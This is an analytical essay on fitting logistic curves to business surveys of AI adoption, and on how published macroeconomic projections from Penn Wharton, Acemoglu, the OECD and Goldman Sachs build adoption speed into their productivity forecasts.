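Kent Applied lists 24 BTOS surveys with the same wording, the first covering 3–16 November 2025 and the last 21 September–4 October 2026. The Census Bureau gives 19.8% for the survey collected up to 3 May, which matches Kent Applied's figure for the two weeks the question covered. The average share over successive blocks of six surveys rose from 17.9% to 18.9%, 20.8% and then 23.3%.

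The first and last surveys are 0.88 years apart. With a ceiling of 100%,

$$k = \frac{\ln(24.6/75.4) - \ln(17.3/82.7)}{0.88} = \frac{-1.120 + 1.565}{0.88} \approx 0.50$$

Other ceilings need a higher k. The last two columns use all 24 surveys. The typical miss is the root-mean-square gap between the curve and the surveys.

| Ceiling K | k, first and last survey | Spread time | Share in October 2031 | k, all 24 surveys | Typical miss |
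|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 3.2 years | 30% | 1.28 | 0.60 points |
| 50% | 0.69 | 6.4 years | 48% | 0.67 | 0.48 points |
| 75% | 0.55 | 7.9 years | 66% | 0.54 | 0.46 points |
| 100% | 0.50 | 8.7 years | 80% | 0.50 | 0.45 points |

Least squares does not help in choosing a ceiling here. The misses for ceilings of 50% and 100% differ by 0.03 percentage points, far less than the variation between surveys. An exponential with no ceiling fits slightly better than any of these curves, with a miss of 0.44 points, although it puts the share of firms using AI in 2031 at 173%. It fits well because growth sped up during the year. The share grew by 6%, then 10%, then 12% from one block of six surveys to the next, while percentage growth on a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling always slows.

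More data will help distinguish a ceiling of 50% from one of 100%, but not soon. The two curves will still be less than one percentage point apart in April 2027. They reach 33% and 35% in October 2027, then 40% and 47% a year later.

### Keeping the old and new questions apart

The Census Bureau changed the BTOS question in November 2025, so the earlier data need a separate fit. Joining the two series makes adoption look too fast. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that the old series rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in its last survey, in October 2025. With a ceiling of 100%, k is 0.51 for the old series and 0.50 for the new one, but 0.70 when calculated from the first and last points of the joined series. The question change alone cuts the estimated spread time from almost nine years to about six. The jump from 10% to 17.3% between the two series equals about 15 months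 of growth at the usual pace.

The old question was also narrower, so its ceiling is lower. A modeller should therefore give each series its own ceiling and midpoint.

The old series can still help to estimate k, because at such low shares the ceiling has little effect on the estimate, which is 0.51 with a ceiling of 100% and 0.54 with 50%. Using this k to work out the new series' ceiling requires assuming that k is the same under both wordings, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. A k of 0.51 implies a ceiling of about 95%, but a k of 0.60 implies 61%.

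The new wording also ended a useful check on forecasts. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans. In October 2025, 14% expected to be using AI to produce goods or services within six months, but the question about that use was dropped from the survey before the six months were up.

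The fits also leave out the two surveys since the second rewording in October 2026. The 100% curve gives 24.2% and 24.6% for these surveys, close to the actual 24.2% and 25.0%.

### Testing early fits on computers and the internet

Computers at work are a good test because 25% of workers used one in 1984, about the same as the share of firms that use AI now. The table shows what a modeller would have forecast for October 2003 from the first two or three surveys. Three surveys are enough to determine all three parameters, including the ceiling.

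| Series | Surveys used | Ceiling | Forecast for 2003 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using a computer | 1984, 1989 | 100% (assumed) | 74% | 56% |
| Workers using a computer | 1984, 1989 | 50% (assumed) | 49% | 56% |
| Workers using a computer | 1984, 1989, 1993 | 66% (fitted) | 60% | 56% |
| Homes with a computer | 1984, 1989, 1993 | 184% (fitted) | 62% | 62% |
| Homes with a computer, older figures | 1984, 1989, 1993 | 67% (fitted) | 46% | 62% |
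| Workers using the internet | 1997, 2001 | 100% (assumed) | 63% | 42% |

With two surveys, the forecast depends mostly on the assumed ceiling. The errors are small at first. For 1993, the same two curves give 48% and 43%, and the actual share was 46%. But a 2031 forecast for AI is a long-range one, because k is much higher for AI than it was for computers. Five years of AI adoption cover more of the curve than the 14 years from 1989 to 2003 did for computers.

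It is partly luck that the third survey seems to solve the problem. If the 1989 figure had been 36% instead of 37%, the fitted ceiling would have been 97% and the forecast 70%. At 38%, they would have been 56% and 55%. No survey is accurate enough to support a forecast that changes this much when one figure shifts by a percentage point.

Home computers show the same sensitivity in published data. In *Access Denied*, Kominski and Newburger (1999) report that 7.9% of households had a computer in 1984, 14.4% in 1989 and 22.8% in 1993. A logistic curve through these points has an impossible ceiling of 184%, yet it forecasts 62% for 2003, the same share that the Benton Institute's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* reports. *Access and Use Issues* quotes earlier Census figures of just over 8% for 1984 and 15% for 1989. If we use these instead, taking the 1984 figure as 8.2%, the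 ceiling drops to a plausible 67% but the forecast is 16 points too low, so a plausible ceiling doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

The internet forecast is too high partly because of another change in the question. Kominski and Newburger's figures imply that 8 or 9% of workers used the internet at work in 1997. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) gives 38.3% for 2001 and 41.7% for 2003, but it counts e-mail as internet use. Even if the comparable figure for 1997 had been 20%, the forecast for 2003 would still have been too high, at 50%.

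### How badly published forecasts have missed

Van den Bulte and Lilien measured the problem in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), using the Bass curve. When researchers estimate the ceiling from the data, the estimate is often close to the last observed share. Across twelve innovations, each 10% rise in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and lowered the imitation coefficient, the Bass curve's counterpart to k, by about 10%. In simulations with realistic data, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and the imitation coefficient 30% too high. For six innovations, more flexible models with extra parameters gave estimates that changed even more as new data arrived.

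Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the midpoint close to the present. They suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows sharply early on. For AI in the BTOS, twice the current level is about 50%, and a curve with that ceiling has its midpoint in late October 2026, so an early fit that produces those numbers is suspect.

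Fitting a growth curve to a few years of data can go wrong, as a forecast of internet use shows. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) used growth curves to conclude that the boom was over, with 68% of people online in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% elsewhere, and that significant growth in the rest of the world would have to wait a couple of decades. But by 2015 nearly half of the world's population was online, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why is internet growth slowing down?* (2016), so use outside America and Europe must have risen well above 8%. American use also kept rising, and a forecast reported in eWeek's *Forrester Finds Half of World's Population Will Be Online by 2017* put it at more than 80%.

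Early adoption data sometimes can't support any estimate of a market's final size. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) could not estimate this size directly for most of the countries it studied, including China, Japan and the United States, because growth there had not yet started to slow. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) gets an estimate from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve, but with an extremely wide confidence region. *Forecasting* (2020) describes lookup tables that give the uncertainty in all three parameters, based on which part of the curve has been observed and the error in each data point.

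### Taking the ceiling from other evidence

The simplest remedy is to fix the ceiling before fitting. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it to the total number of cars on the road and estimates only the growth rate and the midpoint. This makes the fit stable, but it assumes that every car will eventually be electric.

The obvious ceiling for an AI adoption curve is the estimated share of tasks that are exposed, meaning AI could do them or speed them up. This is a reasonable ceiling for the share of tasks done with AI, but a poor one for the share of firms using AI, because a firm counts as a user if it uses AI for anything. Suppose 40% of tasks are exposed and a firm does ten kinds of task, each with an independent 40% chance of exposure. The chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99%. Exposure estimates also go out of date whenever AI improves.

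In the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found adoption of 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. A ceiling of 50% for all firms is still possible, because most firms are small and small firms use AI less. In a chart by Willison, adoption averaged 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% among those with fewer than five over the six surveys to early October 2026. But a 50% ceiling now requires small firms to level off well below the rate that the leading firms have already reached.

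### Using historical growth rates as a prior

A modeller can also start from the growth rates of earlier technologies and update them with AI data. Sandberg and colleagues tested a version of this on artificial data. They took five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated the process 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they didn't know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. The test was a little easy, because they allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. The scatter in the estimates was also larger when they knew the growth rate, at 0.19 compared with 0.14.

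For a simple update, take the earlier values of k for factory motors (0.17), homes with electricity (0.12), computers at work (0.15) and hybrid corn (0.53, the geometric mean of the four states). Their geometric mean is 0.20, and the standard deviation of their logarithms is 0.66. Assume that ln k follows a normal distribution with these values. Each ceiling needs its own k to match the BTOS, so its weight is proportional to

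$$\exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\right), \qquad z = \frac{\ln k - \ln 0.20}{0.66}$$

| Ceiling | k needed | z | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.28 | 2.8 | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.8 | 25% | 21% |
| 75% | 0.54 | 1.5 | 25% | 35% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.4 | 25% | 42% |

A history of slow adoption raises the average forecast for October 2031 from 56% of firms to about two-thirds. This is because the current growth rate is already known, and a slower curve can match it only if adoption is still far from its ceiling.

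This calculation ignores how well each curve fits. If survey errors were independent, the fit would favour a ceiling of 100% over one of 50% by about four to one, but it would favour no ceiling even more, so it is safer to leave the fit out.

The prior is debatable. It rests on only four technologies, whose adoption was measured as shares of horsepower, homes, workers and farmland, not firms. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports average imitation coefficients of 0.38 to 0.53 for new products. Centring the prior on 0.45, with the same width, gives an average forecast of about 62%, but according to the same textbook chapter, estimates of this coefficient tend to be too high. Other AI series don't settle the matter. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) gets a k of 0.25 from McKinsey's surveys of AI use and 0.13 from job advertisements, both with poor fits, and sets k at 0.85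 for AI agents. The corresponding spread times are 18, 34 and 5 years.

The prior also conflicts with the data in a more basic way. Even with a ceiling of 100%, the k that fits the AI data is three times that of factory motors. AI may be spreading faster. But if it slows down after a fast start, as motors did, all the forecasts with high ceilings are too high for 2031.

### Letting the ceiling rise

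A fixed ceiling may be the wrong assumption for a technology that keeps improving. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls the resulting error "low ceiling bias" and adds three logistic curves, one each for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous AI. This takes nine parameters instead of three. A year of data can't determine even three, so nearly all of the nine must be set by judgment.

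A single curve with a moving ceiling needs fewer assumptions. Suppose k is 0.69 and the ceiling rises by five percentage points a year, from 50% in October 2026 to 75% in October 2031. Adoption then reaches 64% by October 2031, compared with 48% if the ceiling stays at 50%. A rising ceiling could also explain why growth sped up during 2026, but so could noise. However, the modeller must forecast AI's capabilities to set the ceiling, and any error in that forecast will also affect the adoption forecast. In a model such as GATE, the ceiling can follow the forecast share of tasks that AI can do, as long as the adoption data also measure tasks.

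## How published AI projections set adoption, and what the choice does to output

In one well-known projection, AI does about a fifth of the tasks it could do by the mid-2030s, and in another it does between 30% and 63%. Both base their adoption assumptions on the history of earlier technologies, and the choice of adoption assumption affects projected output as much as any assumption about AI itself.

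### The Penn Wharton projection, step by step

Arnon's 2025 projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model sets out its steps more fully than most. It multiplies five numbers:

$$\text{TFP gain} = E \times q \times s \times \lambda \times A$$

- E is the share of the economy exposed to AI, which Arnon puts at 40%.
- q is the share of exposed tasks worth automating, 23%.
- s is the saving in labour costs on an automated task, about 25% with current tools.
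- λ is labour's share of the income from exposed tasks.
- A is the adoption rate, the share of profitable tasks that firms have actually automated.

The first four give the long-run gain. If λ is 60%, complete adoption of today's tools would raise TFP by only 1.4%. But Arnon expects the share of GDP that AI affects (E × q) to rise from just under 10% to around 15% over about two decades, and the labour saving to eventually reach 40%. With those values the long-run gain is 3.6%.

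For A, Arnon uses adoption curves for the PC, the internet, cloud computing and the smartphone, each dated from its first mass-market product. The projection pools the curves and extends their shared pattern to 35 years after launch, which is 2057 for ChatGPT, although only the PC is that old.

The projected gains are modest. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. TFP and GDP are 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Once adoption is complete, growth stays just under 0.04 points a year above its old rate, because the industries most exposed to AI also grow faster and become a larger part of the economy.

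### Users are not tasks

The formula needs the share of profitable tasks that firms have automated, but none of the four historical curves measures that.

| Technology | What the curve counts |
|---|---|
| PC and internet | Workers who use one at work |
| Cloud computing | All employees of firms that use it in production |
| Smartphone | All job advertisements in industries where at least 2% of them mention it |

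If one team in a company of 1,000 people runs its production software in the cloud, all 1,000 count as adopters. The smartphone curve uses an even looser definition, under which an entire industry counts as having adopted the technology once 2% of its job advertisements mention it. Arnon chose the 2% threshold because it reproduces survey results for other technologies, but had no survey of smartphone use at work to check it against.

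This wouldn't matter if each user automated the same share of tasks from the start. Only 56% of workers used a computer 22 years after the IBM PC, yet in Arnon's projection, firms adopt AI almost fully by about 2040. That is possible only if the end of the pooled curve represents 100% of profitable tasks. If every user automated half of their profitable tasks on their first day of use and never any more, the task curve would be half as high as the user curve at every date, and rescaling both to end at 100% would make them identical.

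If people start with one or two tasks and add others over the years, the user curve rises earlier than the task curve, and projections based on users show the gains too early. There is slight evidence of this for generative AI. Between 2024 and August 2026, the share of workers using it rose by 22% and the share of work hours spent using it rose by 29%, so use per user has increased, but not by much so far.

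Workers' own reports suggest an error in the other direction. In August 2026, they said AI saved them 2.1% of their hours. If they put that time into equally productive work, TFP would already be about 1.3% higher, again with λ at 60%, whereas Arnon's growth figures add up to less than 0.1% by the end of 2026. Workers may exaggerate the savings, or the 23% may be too low. The most likely explanation is that most of the saved time hasn't become output yet, since nearly nine in ten executives report no effect on their firm's productivity.

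### Acemoglu's ten years

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) developed the framework that Arnon uses, but has no adoption curve. In Acemoglu's calculation, as summarized in the critical review *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and firms can profitably automate 23% of those, which comes to 4.6% of GDP. The working-paper version puts the TFP gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years. Dividing 0.66% by 4.6% gives an average cost saving of about 14% on the affected tasks.

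Acemoglu's calculation treats every task that becomes profitable to automate within ten years as automated by year ten. A modeller who expects firms to have automated only 60% of those tasks by then would cut the gain to 0.4%.

Most of the gap between Acemoglu's 0.66% and Arnon's 1.5% comes from which tasks they count as exposed to AI, not from adoption. Both start from the same ratings of which tasks AI can do, but Arnon includes tasks that AI could do 50 to 90% of, while Acemoglu leaves them out. Including them doubles exposure, which on its own would raise Acemoglu's figure to 1.3%.

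Acemoglu and Arnon also interpret the 23% differently. It comes from a study of computer vision which, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, found that firms could profitably automate about 23% of the automatable tasks "within the next 10 years". Acemoglu uses it as a ten-year figure. Arnon uses it as the share that firms will eventually automate, lets it rise over time, and multiplies it by an adoption rate that takes decades to reach 100%. Both uses stretch the evidence, because a camera system that inspects goods on a production line has very different costs from a chatbot subscription.

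### The OECD's three speeds

OECD economists have published several versions of their projection. The first, *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), projected that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, and named adoption speed as one of the two main influences on the result. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) raises the top of the range to 0.9 points.

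Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) give the fullest treatment of adoption in *AI meets trade*, which covers 76 economies. They multiply a 30% productivity gain on each exposed task by the share of tasks exposed and by the rise in adoption over ten years. They model adoption as a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80% and three speeds. The speeds are based on how far earlier technologies had spread ten years after a user-friendly version appeared, which was 23% for electricity, 40% for computers and the internet, and 60% for mobile phones.

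The starting point for the United States is 6% of firms in 2024. In the fast case adoption rises by 57 points over ten years, to 63%, and in the slow case it reaches about 30%. These figures are enough to recover the growth rate:

$$k = \frac{1}{10}\left[\ln\frac{63}{80-63} - \ln\frac{6}{80-6}\right] = \frac{1.31 + 2.51}{10} \approx 0.38$$

The same calculation gives a k of 0.20 for the slow case. The spread time is about 12 years in the fast case and 22 years in the slow case. For the medium case, the effect on income implies that American adoption reaches roughly 44%, which makes k about 0.27 and the spread time 16 years.

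Compared with the medium case, fast adoption raises the average gain by about 50% and slow adoption lowers it by about 40%. For the United States, AI adds 0.4 to 1.2 points a year to growth in income per person across the three main scenarios. The slow scenario also assumes less capable AI than the other two, so adoption doesn't explain the whole range. An earlier version for the G7 countries, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), also pairs slow adoption with less capable AI. In that version, AI adds 0.2 to 0.4 points a year to labour productivity growth in the slow scenario and 0.8 to 1.3 in the fast one.

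*AI meets trade* acknowledges the mismatch between firms and tasks. The ideal measure would be how intensively firms use AI in every exposed task, but no statistical office collects that data. The paper instead counts only firms that use AI in core functions, meaning the production of goods or services. In 2024 that was about 4% of American firms before adjustments, compared with 9% that used AI for anything. This is a sensible way to exclude light users, but it still counts a firm in full if it uses AI in one part of its production.

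The historical speeds already look low. In the old Census series, whose survey question also referred to producing goods or services, k was about 0.52 from 2023 to 2025 assuming an 80% ceiling, which is faster than the mobile phone case. The OECD economists recognise that recent growth points to the fast path, but they prefer the medium one because using AI in core functions will probably require large investments in data, skills and reorganisation. This objection is reasonable, but it supports a productivity delay or a lower ceiling, and a lower k is a crude way to represent either.

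The starting share can affect projected adoption even more than the speed does. Every country follows the same curve, so Chile, at 1% in 2024, is about five years behind the United States. For India, a statistical model based on internet use and income puts adoption at 0.04%, while surveys suggest about 9.3%. On the fast curve, 2% of firms adopt by 2034 if India starts from the model's estimate, compared with 69% if it starts from the survey figure.

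The OECD projection has no equivalent of q, the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate. The share of firms does that job too. This makes it possible to compare the three projections on one scale, the share of exposed tasks that AI does after about ten years:

| Projection | Share of exposed tasks done with AI | How adoption enters |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 23% | All profitable tasks count after ten years |
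| Arnon, 2035 | About 19–25% | Pooled curve, applied to profitable tasks |
| *AI meets trade*, United States, 2034 | 30–63% | Logistic curve for firms |

Arnon's row is calculated from the 1.5% gain, using a λ of 60% and a labour saving between 25% and 33%. AI does more of the exposed work even in the OECD's electricity case than under Arnon's pooled curve, although Arnon draws on technologies that spread much faster. A modeller who compared only which historical technologies the two projections use would wrongly expect Arnon's to have AI doing more of the work.

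### Goldman Sachs and the PC

Goldman Sachs bases its projection directly on the history of productivity, without an adoption curve. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July research note by the bank's economist Elsie Peng, who studied how computing affected productivity in different industries. Productivity fell slightly for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the IBM PC's in 1981, AI's gains should appear around 2030 and peak around 2034.

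Because these delays already include the technology's spread, they replace an adoption curve.

These dates are uncertain. Counted from 1981, the same pattern puts the PC's gains at 1989 and their peak at 1993, but American productivity growth didn't speed up until 1995 or later. Lichtenberg himself says the PC boom took 15 years to show up in national data, and the same lag counted from ChatGPT's release would end in 2037. The lag may be longer in national data because industries invested in computers at different times, which would spread the national effect over a longer period than the effect in any one industry.

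Peng attributes the delay mostly to reorganisation. Each dollar of computing and communications hardware required at least $1.70 of other investment, such as software, data systems and new ways of working. Spending on reorganisation picked up only in the mid-1990s. Hardware investment is now rising faster than it did then, but investment in reorganisation seems to be rising more slowly. If so, the PC is a somewhat optimistic guide to AI, although official statistics may miss some of the spending.

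McElheran and co-authors also report direct evidence of an initial dip for AI. Their abstract in the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) says that American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI lost productivity and profitability at first and gained later, with the losses concentrated in older businesses. The data are from 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and concern machines and factories more than office work.

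### Two borrowed growth rates

Some papers take k from another technology or another survey and use it directly in a model. Converting k to a spread time makes it easier to see whether that value is plausible.

| Source of k | k | Spread time |
|---|---|---|
| China's internet use, 2001–2011 | 0.38 | 12 years |
| McKinsey surveys of AI use (lower bound) | 0.25 | 18 years |
| Value chosen for AI agents in San Francisco | 0.85 | 5 years |
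| Gartner forecast for AI agents (upper bound) | 2.1 | 2 years |

The first value comes from *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (Qian and Liu, 2025), which simulates an economy of people and AI agents. Qian and Liu take the value from a logistic fit to the share of Chinese people online, but use it for AI's capability, not its adoption. How fast people get internet connections is not evidence of how fast AI improves. They fix adoption at 15% of capital, based on a report that 15% of Chinese enterprises had adopted generative AI.

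The value of k hardly affects their result. In their model, AI raises output by 23.4% after 20 years, but putting their parameters into the output equation gives a gain of about 22% in the starting year. The capability curve adds only the last one or two percentage points, and the rest comes from assigning AI 15% of capital from the outset.

The other three values are from *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, by Gupta and Kumar. The upper bound is based on a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the share of business applications with a built-in AI agent would rise from under 5% in 2025 to 40% by the end of 2026. An eightfold rise in one year means k is about ln 8, or 2.1. But the forecast covers what software companies will include in their products, regardless of how much anyone uses it.

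Gupta and Kumar also test other values of k. In San Francisco, the share of occupations above their threshold for moderate risk in 2027 is 2.5% with k at 0.40 and 87.3% with k at 1.20, a 35-fold difference. This difference reflects the threshold more than adoption. Their formula puts adoption in 2027 at about 69% in the first case and 89% in the second, and many occupations' scores cross the threshold between those two levels. By 2030, the shares of occupations above the threshold are 69.9% and 94.1%.

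The midpoint is more doubtful than k. The paper places it in spring 2024 with a ceiling of 92%, which implies that adoption of AI agents in San Francisco had already reached 46% by then. But in a mid-2025 McKinsey survey that the paper also cites, only 23% of enterprises were scaling up their use of agents.

### A test with a small, fixed gain

How much does k matter for output? Suppose AI will eventually raise output by 3%, firms have adopted 20% of its profitable uses today, and the ceiling is 100%. The gain after t years is 3% multiplied by the adoption share:

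$$\frac{3\%}{1 + 4e^{-kt}}$$

| Growth rate k | Today | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

After five years the fastest curve gives twice the gain of the slowest, a difference of 1.4% of output, or less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. After 20 years the difference has almost disappeared. A modeller forecasting GDP in 2046 with a fixed 3% gain could choose any of these values and get nearly the same answer, and would do better to work on estimating the size of the gain.

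Arnon's long-run figures depend little on the pooled curve because firms have adopted AI almost completely by 2075 on any reasonable path. The 3.7% reflects exposure, profitability and cost savings.

### When the frontier keeps moving

The result changes if AI's potential keeps growing. In another abstract for the American Economic Association session, Baily and co-authors compare AI with the light bulb and the microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity growth only while they were spreading, but the microscope kept contributing because it helped people make further discoveries. They find signs that generative AI has a lasting effect like the microscope's, in which case a fixed 3% gain would be the wrong model.

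Suppose instead that AI raises potential output by 20% a year, as it can in a model like GATE. Actual output then depends on whether firms adopt AI once or have to adopt each improvement separately. If a firm that has AI receives every later improvement automatically, like a software update, the adoption share approaches 100% and the economy catches up with its potential. If each improvement requires new training, approvals and procedures, most firms will always be without the latest ones.

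For the second case, let each improvement start at an adoption share A₀ and follow a logistic curve to 100%. Its average delay is the area between that curve and full adoption:

$$L = \int_0^{\infty}\left[1 - A(a)\right]da = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1}{A_0}$$

where a is the number of years since the improvement appeared. With A₀ at 20%, the average delay is 6.4 years if k is 0.25, 3.2 years if k is 0.5 and 1.9 years if k is 0.85. This converts a growth rate into the fixed delay of the shortfall formula. At 20% growth, output eventually settles 72%, 47% or 32% below its potential and stays there.

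The next table shows how far output with k at 0.25 falls below output with k at 0.85 in each model.

| What AI adds | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% in total | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% a year, adopted once | 31% | 21% | 3% |
| 20% a year, each improvement adopted separately | 27% | 49% | 59% |

AI use probably falls between the last two rows. A worker who already pays for a chatbot gets a better model without doing anything, while a hospital that has approved one diagnostic system may need a new approval for its successor. A modeller who assumes a fast-growing frontier therefore has to decide how much of each improvement reaches existing users automatically. None of the published projections discussed here does this, although in the long run that decision matters more than whether k is 0.25 or 0.85.

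### Reporting a joint range

Because k, the ceiling and the productivity delay are all uncertain, varying one while holding the others at preferred values can make a forecast look much more certain than it is. It is better to run every combination and report the results at several dates.

The 3% example has 27 combinations of k (0.25, 0.5 and 0.85), ceiling (50%, 75% and 100%) and productivity delay (0, 5 and 10 years). The lower rows of the table show how much the gain rises when one parameter changes, averaged over the nine combinations of the other two.

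| | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest gain | 0.0–2.8% | 0.6–3.0% | 1.3–3.0% |
| Raising k from 0.25 to 0.85 | +0.2 points | +0.5 points | +0.2 points |
| Raising the ceiling from 50% to 100% | +0.3 points | +0.7 points | +1.4 points |
| Cutting the productivity delay from 10 years to 0 | +1.6 points | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

For the first ten years, the productivity delay affects output most. With a ten-year delay, output five years from now depends on adoption five years ago, when hardly anyone used generative AI. After 20 years the ceiling matters most, because adoption has nearly reached it. The growth rate k is never the most important of the three, though it gets most of the attention in work on adoption.

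The ranking changes if A counts only work that firms have already redesigned around AI, so there is no productivity delay. Then k and the ceiling matter about equally after five years (each changes the gain by 0.9 points), and the ceiling matters more after that.

The modeller can also rule out combinations of k and the ceiling that don't match adoption's current growth rate. If the share is 20% and growing by 40% a year, k must be 0.67 for a ceiling of 50% and 0.5 for a ceiling of 100%. Keeping only pairs that match, and leaving out the productivity delay, narrows the five-year range from 1.0–2.8% to 1.4–2.3%. The modeller should show both ranges, because the narrower one relies on a year or two of survey data.

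The results in the table change considerably when the frontier grows quickly. If each improvement has to spread separately, the productivity delay adds to the average delay L, and at 20% growth each extra year of delay leaves output permanently 18% lower. A ceiling that stays at 50% reduces output even more, because it halves AI's contribution to growth every year rather than halving a one-off gain. The range of forecasts then widens with the horizon, whereas it narrows in the 3% example.
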